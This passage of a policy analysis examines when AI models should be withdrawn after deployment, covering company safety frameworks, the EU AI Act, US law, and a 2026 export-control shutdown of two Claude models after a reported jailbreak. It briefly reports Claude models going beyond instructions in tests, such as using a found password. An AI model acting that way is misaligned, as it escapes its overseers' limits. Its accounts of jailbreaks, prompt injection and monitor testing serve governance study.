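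If the same wording also produces new attacks on current hospital and banking software that no other available tool could produce, all four scores are high and the developer has an emergency. If instead only one researcher knows the wording, and each attack takes her a week of expert work, capability gain and breadth stay high while the other two scores fall. The developer then has more time, but the danger is still much greater than with the printer.

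Adding up the scores would hide this difference. The printer case and the researcher's case each have two high scores and two low ones, but only the researcher's jailbreak gives an attacker something new. Capability gain should count for more than the other three scores, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm even if it spreads easily.

Capability gain also measures marginal risk, so it has the same weakness as Google's argument from rival models. A jailbreak of Fable 5 looks less serious if a poorly protected competitor already gives the same help.

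Anthropic promised to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. In its June proposal, it did not say how severe a jailbreak must be before it takes a model offline. A developer scoring jailbreaks of its own product also has an interest in low scores. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects jailbreaks to continue but thinks strong defences can keep attacks to a minimum. It recommends that the US government set up its own process for assessing new jailbreaks.

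### Dangers that restrictions on users miss

Refusals, classifiers and bans all depend on the developer running the model. Someone who steals the weights can run it without any of them, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Figures for jailbreak resistance wouldn't apply to the stolen copy, and withdrawing the model from customers wouldn't stop the thief from using it. Outsiders also have much less evidence about theft than about jailbreaks. Red-team results show how often jailbreaks succeed, but the security controls and certifications Anthropic reports don't show how often a capable thief would.

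Attackers can also reach a model through an innocent user, so checking or banning users doesn't help. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the model will obey them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time. It resisted attacks that tried to make it fetch private data only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent. These figures cover the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI added filters and other protections around it.

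A model can also go beyond its instructions without any attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models did so in 2026 during tests deliberately run without cyber safeguards. In ordinary use, output classifiers might stop a model from writing an obvious attack. They are less likely to flag a model that finishes a legitimate task by using a password it has found, because each step can look like normal work.

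Limits on the model's own actions are more useful here. A developer or customer can run the model in a sealed environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve important steps. In OpenAI's test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, and before every financial transaction. Automated monitors can watch the other steps, but UK AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of simulated attacks can make tests of these monitors misleading. These controls also have to cover the developer's own tests.

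## When do company rules and laws call for withdrawal?

Safeguards can fail after a model is in use. Someone may publish a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix quickly, or the developer may discover, as Anthropic did with its contractor chats, that a filter was not running. Company policies and laws set out what should happen when a model is dangerous or its protections fall short, but most focus on the decision to release it, and only a few deal directly with a model that people already use.

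### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, had an explicit clause on removing a model from service. The clause applied when a model needed ASL-3 protections and Anthropic could not provide them immediately. Anthropic could keep offering a model whose dangerous capabilities had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, as long as it had those protections in place and the model needed nothing stronger.

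In that case Anthropic had to act "promptly" to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It could start with a stopgap that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but was quicker or simpler to set up, such as blocking some answers or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic committed to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold. The original could return once Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard.

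If someone had published a universal jailbreak for biology in June 2025 and Anthropic had been unable to repair the classifiers, the company could have sent all biology questions to Claude Sonnet 4, which it had found to be below the threshold. If attackers could still get dangerous answers from Opus 4 by disguising their questions, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Opus 4 and offer everyone Sonnet 4 instead.

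The rules on theft were similar. If Anthropic could not protect a model's weights to the required standard, it could move them to an isolated network, and if that failed, it had to delete them. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. It could then resume training even if the safeguards for customers were not ready.

Anthropic had a lot of discretion under this policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a stopgap was adequate, and only had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy set no deadline for acting "promptly" and no passing score for safeguard tests. Anthropic also said it should rarely need the stronger restrictions, because stopgaps were available.

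In a footnote, Anthropic said it might also lower its own requirements if a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

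### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no clause on taking a model offline. Anthropic also removed its statement that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers had taken that statement as a pledge to pause.

Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It said the paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

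This argument explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause development much better than it explains why Anthropic dropped the withdrawal clause. A company that replaces a deployed model with a weaker one can keep training new models and doing safety research. It would lose revenue and some customers, which could eventually slow its research, but a short suspension would not stop it from competing. Anthropic could have kept the withdrawal clause even after dropping the pledge to pause.

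*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, gives another reason for the change. It points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. That incentive can make the published findings less reliable. The new policy reduces it by making the consequences milder, so outsiders may get findings that are more honest but lead to less action.

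Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, it promises to extend protections of that strength to a wider range of uses and to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the threat. If Anthropic departs from the practices it described in a Risk Report, it must either return to them or track and report the change. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these minimum commitments.

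Anthropic did keep some promises to delay development and deployment, but they depend on its competitors.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

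Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on the pace of AI research. A finding that a model could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger either.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. That makes these promises more relevant, but they probably still don't require a delay. A week later OpenAI released a model that it rated High in AI self-improvement, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close. It would also struggle to show that every competitor could make a strong safety argument, given how cheaply FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards on Grok. The word "delay" also fits a future release better than a product already in use.

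In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, the policy's appendix said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where its promises about competitors did not apply. This wording is broad enough to include suspending a model already in use, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

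### Was the old pledge ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post explaining the change, he argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had openly said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

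In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter replied that Anthropic could simply have written that its commitment depended on other companies. The commenter thought the old text clearly presented an unconditional policy, so making it conditional was a massive change.

The 2025 text supports both of them to some extent. Its opening summary described a public commitment without conditions, and the exception was in footnote 17. But the exception was narrower than Karnofsky's account suggests. It applied only if a particular rival created a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent protections, so a general fear of falling behind would not have been enough. Williams and Freund report that the exception in the first version of the policy, from 2023, was narrower still and covered only an "extreme emergency".

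They were less worried than others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have brought public scrutiny that a candid Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, will follow.

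### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity to anyone outside the company. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the framework's table of thresholds lists only security controls. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

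The responses listed in the table do not include removing a released model, and a halt to development would not by itself take a product away from customers. If OpenAI discovered after release that a model was more dangerous than it had thought, its general promise not to deploy such models without sufficient safeguards would be a reason not to leave the model in service unchanged. But OpenAI could keep that promise by adding safeguards, and the table gives no deadline for doing so.

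OpenAI's actions in August 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, although it adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. These measures, like the pauses in Astra work and training, applied inside the company.

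The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's framework also has an exception, which allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. That condition makes the exception stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, although OpenAI would judge whether it had met the condition.

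Google's framework also focuses on judging risk before release. In the first version, from May 2024, Google said it would pause further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. Pausing "further" deployment could mean stopping a wider rollout while existing customers kept their access. In a February 2025 revision, Google added that it would keep reviewing its safety case after release and might update the safeguards on deployed models. This addition does not commit Google to removing a model if the updated safeguards fail.

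### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common industry rule is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

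The commitments do not mention withdrawal, but the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life. If "deploy" includes continuing to run a model for customers, a company that learned after release that the risk was intolerable, and could not reduce it, would have to stop. A company could reply that "deploy" refers only to the original decision to release. The first reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, because releasing a model does not make an intolerable risk acceptable.

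The commitments have little practical force under either reading, because they are voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that the policy helped it meet the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 does not mention them, and Anthropic's refusal in that version to promise a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with their promise about the extreme case.

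### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" for stopping further supply and "recall" for measures that reach existing users, such as disabling the system. An order to remove a hosted model for everyone in the EU would probably involve both.

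The Commission would normally take several steps before making such a request. It can demand documents from the provider, and if these are not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself, using an interface or the source code. An independent scientific panel can also alert the office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then open a structured dialogue and make any safeguards the provider offers legally binding, which could end the case without a withdrawal.

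Article 93 is vague about the evidence the Commission needs. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, the Commission must have an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", as it does for every measure. It would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to remove a model than to request a new filter, and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. A careful Commission would therefore want an evaluation first, and evidence that milder measures would not work.

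A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability would probably not be enough to substantiate a concern about a deployed model, because that is hard to do without evidence on the model's safeguards too. The statement is a good reason to open an evaluation.

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot turn the model off itself, and its request covers only the EU market. Providers also have until August 2027 to meet the Act's obligations for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including Anthropic's original Claude Opus 4.

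### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the companies' own frameworks. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for error. They may develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, signatories must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". They must also improve their safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead.

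This rule applies to models already in service, because a company can recall only a model it has released. It also means that Anthropic still has some duty to withdraw models, even though it deleted the one it had set for itself. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly covers specific regulatory duties, and includes sections on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and on responding to critical safety incidents. Anyone who wants to know what these companies must do about a deployed model therefore has to read their compliance documents as well as their better-known safety policies.

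The code's weakness is that the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that sets a generous standard may never have to withdraw anything. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to challenge that judgement, which no outside body can do under the Seoul commitments.

### American law

The US government used export controls to force two deployed models offline in June 2026. State laws written specifically for frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure.

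California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not authorize the state to order a model withdrawn, and a finding that a model is dangerous does not by itself make offering it illegal.

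SB 53 can still make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to suspend a model when safeguards fail, but leaves the model running, California can penalise it. A company can avoid this by not making the promise, by publishing a revised framework with its reasons, or by keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate policy. Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, so the state may not be able to enforce everything in the policy.

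New York came closer to a ban with the RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The prohibition would have made the act stronger but hard to apply, because a court would have had to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk while experts disagreed about the size of the danger.

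Federal arrangements specifically for frontier models have relied on cooperation. The White House review of GPT-6 Astra before its release was voluntary, as was the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. Even if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate, the accord would not give the government the power to remove the model.

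### The rules compared

| Instrument | On a finding of dangerous capability | On a finding of inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Apply ASL-3 protections and check whether the model needs more | Use an equivalent stopgap; if none is adequate, take the model offline |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | For weapons, maintain or extend ASL-3-level protections; for AI research, delay only in certain competitive situations | Report the change and its effect on risk; consider a pause |
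| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | High: safeguards matched to the area; Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Do not deploy until the risk is sufficiently minimised |
| Google's framework, 2026 | Assess the remaining risk; a critical level also needs a safety case | Do not release outside the company until the risk is acceptable |
| Seoul commitments | Keep the remaining risk below the company's own threshold | Do not develop or deploy if no safeguards can achieve this |
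| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No automatic removal; the Commission may evaluate the model | The Commission may request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Judge whether the risk is acceptable | Restrict, withdraw or recall as necessary, then reassess |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents; no withdrawal order |
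| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California; no withdrawal order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary outside audits; no withdrawal order |

Anthropic discovered that its contractor chats had lacked a required protection for eleven months. Under its 2025 policy, it would have had to restore the protection promptly, which it could have done by switching on the classifiers. Under its 2026 policy, it had to disclose the gap in its next Risk Report, and it did so that August. Signatories of the EU code would have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable while the classifiers were off. Under California law, the gap would not necessarily count as a critical safety incident, since Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. None of these rules would have required Anthropic to withdraw its models once the classifiers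 were working again. A withdrawal clause matters when a developer can't restore a protection quickly, and Anthropic has removed its clause for that case.

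## What happened when the US government forced two deployed models offline?

The US rules written for frontier AI do not let the government order a model out of service, so in June 2026 it used export law. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. According to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the ban was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

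| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models down | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | No customers | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
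| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | A set of US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with more under discussion |

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Anthropic now thought its new safeguards were good enough. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak. The claim that the US government approved the release rests on one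 unnamed person close to Anthropic, who spoke to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on June 11, according to a Politico report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

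Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if a long discussion about the bypass ended in a 90-minute ultimatum.

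David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Politico reported that Amodei had argued the bypass was narrow. In its later account of the dispute, Anthropic did not address the claim that he had refused a fix.

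### A restriction with the effect of a withdrawal

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg saw. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

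The order's terms restricted the models rather than withdrawing them, because American citizens could keep using both. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes the same distinction. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Reports that the government ordered the models offline worldwide describe the order's effect, not its terms.

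The effect probably didn't surprise officials if, as Sacks says, they had already asked Anthropic to fix the model or take it down. A ban based on nationality is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The ban makes more sense as protection against foreign intelligence services.

### What the government found, and what it published

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published any technical finding about either model. Reporters read copies of Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be true, because a regulation he relied on names that risk, and he could cite it without giving evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US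 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

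CAISI's part in the decision is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic reported at the end of June. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original safeguards before June 12, its work gave little support for an emergency order. CAISI may have tested them only after that date, or it may have thought they were strong but still had one serious hole. It does not appear to have published its results, so the only source for this assessment is Anthropic, which benefits from it.

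Even less public evidence supports the suspicion about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it had got in and how officials knew. Financial Express later wrote that the group might have used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article does not make that connection. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

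Even if the suspicion was correct, it would point to a different problem. Tom's Hardware notes that outsiders had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April by using information from a data breach. A group that got in that way would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, and improving Fable's classifiers would not keep it out.

### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a weapon. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem.

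A reasonable argument lies behind these accusations. Anthropic had itself warned that the underlying model could do great damage, and officials who had just learned of a flaw in its safeguards could not immediately know the flaw's extent. They could restore access later if the alarm proved false, but they could not undo an attack. This argument best supports a short suspension while experts investigate, and it weakens with each week the model stays offline.

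Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day. It then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration attack. If those results are right, banning foreigners from Fable 5 could not keep this particular ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it.

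The comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples. It doesn't show what the same technique could have got from Fable 5 on harder code, which is where the danger lies. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that its classifiers still blocked the more harmful requests. Outsiders cannot check this without Amazon's report and a chance to try the technique on more difficult targets.

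Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On June 12 the company described a few minor, previously known flaws but did not mention the demonstration attack it acknowledged on June 30.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff on the companies' side and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Their accounts are the best outside evidence that the bypass was minor. They aren't fully independent, because Axios also reported that Anthropic had brought in an outside researcher to help assess Amazon's concerns, and its description of that person appears to fit Moussouris.

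The order's public defenders were mostly members of the administration. Lawyers at Mayer Brown questioned its legal basis but gave it some support in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), writing that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That finding concerns what the model could do without safeguards, and it would have been just as true on June 9, when Anthropic released the models with no publicly known government objection.

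Anthropic also objected to the standard the order seemed to set, saying that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no company could release a new one. This objection is sound if the rule is that strict, because UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse, in every system it had tested by December 2025. But Sacks had complained that a developer would not fix a bypass, and a rule covering only such refusals would affect far fewer models. The Commerce Department never published a standard, so other developers could not tell which rule it was applying.

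### What the shutdown cost

Cyber defenders were the first to complain. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and its signatories grew from more than 80 on June 14 to nearly 150 two days later, including executives from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. This was literally true of the Mythos 5 partners, whom Anthropic had chosen because they protect important systems, so an order meant to reduce the risk of hacking also took a tool from people working to prevent it.

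Business customers had to find every product that used the models, including software that switches automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether a replacement met their own rules and their customers' contracts before moving work to it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the disruption was much smaller than if the whole service had shut down.

The order came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier at a valuation above $900 billion. There appears to be no public estimate of the total cost to Anthropic or its customers. Withdrawing an established model would probably cost more, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have built much around it.

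### An untested legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an extra export licence. He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

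The Mayer Brown lawyers identified several problems.

- Export controls cover goods, software and technology that someone transfers. People use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving the model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that such remote access to software was not an export.
- A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think it lacks that power now.
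- The rule on military intelligence refers to particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close allies.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so the court may have little reason to decide whether it had that authority.

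Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked for the technical evidence, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

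Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review was needed, because "is informed" letters don't require the reviews that licence applications do. In S&P Global's account, he explained how the department could use the letter but not how it met the separate requirements of the 2018 act.

Because the letter was simple, a few officials could act within about a day of Amazon's warning, much faster than the European Commission could under its own procedure. Speed would be essential if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak. In this case, it meant that the government restricted the models first and worked through the technical evidence with Anthropic over the next two weeks.

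### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

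The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted checks on who the users were more than they trusted Fable's classifiers. The order of return also shows that the government could distinguish between the two products when it had time, although it had treated them alike on June 12.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says nearly always blocks Amazon's technique but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and by Anthropic's account she was at least partly right. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws that Amazon found with Fable 5, so the classifier does little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws.

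The repair alone probably doesn't explain why the suspension lasted so long, since Anthropic had earlier said such repairs take hours or days. The settlement covered more than the jailbreak. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its misuse reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued existing work. Still, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's cooperation on future releases when he eased the order, which suggests the order also gave the government bargaining power.

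Mythos 5 had always been limited to selected partners, so its return to vetted organisations mostly restored the old arrangement, except that the government now had a say in which organisations got access. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over access for the remaining American partners and for those abroad.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners". After showing the government what the models could do, OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It described the limited release as a short-term step towards a wider one in the following weeks. Axios reported that the company had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

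OpenAI's staged release may not have been a response to the shutdown, because an executive order of June 2 had already asked for a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government before release and choose trusted partners for early access. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, which made a request from that government harder to refuse than it would have been a month earlier.

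Kessler was open about this when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. He also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Until such standards exist, a developer cannot predict which jailbreak will force it to withdraw a product, and it has good reason to accept whatever delay officials request.

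## Do the findings justify withdrawal, or only restriction?

The Commerce Department forced two models offline without publishing an argument for doing so. A complete argument for withdrawing a deployed model needs three premises:

- The model adds danger beyond what other models and tools already make possible.
- Its safeguards leave too much of that danger in place.
- Withdrawal would remove the remaining danger at an acceptable cost.

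### Which premises the determinations supply

Ratings such as OpenAI's High measure how much danger a model adds compared with the tools of 2021, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares frontier AI with traditional attack methods. Neither compares a model with its rivals, so a High rating is better evidence for withdrawing all such models than for withdrawing any one of them. If the developer gave the rating only as a precaution, it is weak evidence for either kind of withdrawal.

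The developers' conclusions about their safeguards go against withdrawal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after deciding that its added protections sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, according to Insider.gr's *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who cites the Critical rating as a reason to withdraw Astra accepts OpenAI's rating but rejects its conclusion about the safeguards. That can be reasonable, because OpenAI has a financial interest in the conclusion that lets it sell the model. But the critic then needs separate evidence about the safeguards, such as UK AISI's record of breaking them.

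It is also unclear how much remaining danger is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as unsolved the question of how developers can combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into an estimate that can guide decisions. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice accepts purely qualitative estimates. A company can therefore report a "low" risk, but nobody can weigh that rating against the value of repairing thousands of software flaws.

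The determinations are weakest on what withdrawal would achieve. Google considers what people can already do with rival models, but developers do not appear to publish estimates of how many attackers would switch to another tool or what customers would lose.

### An invented example

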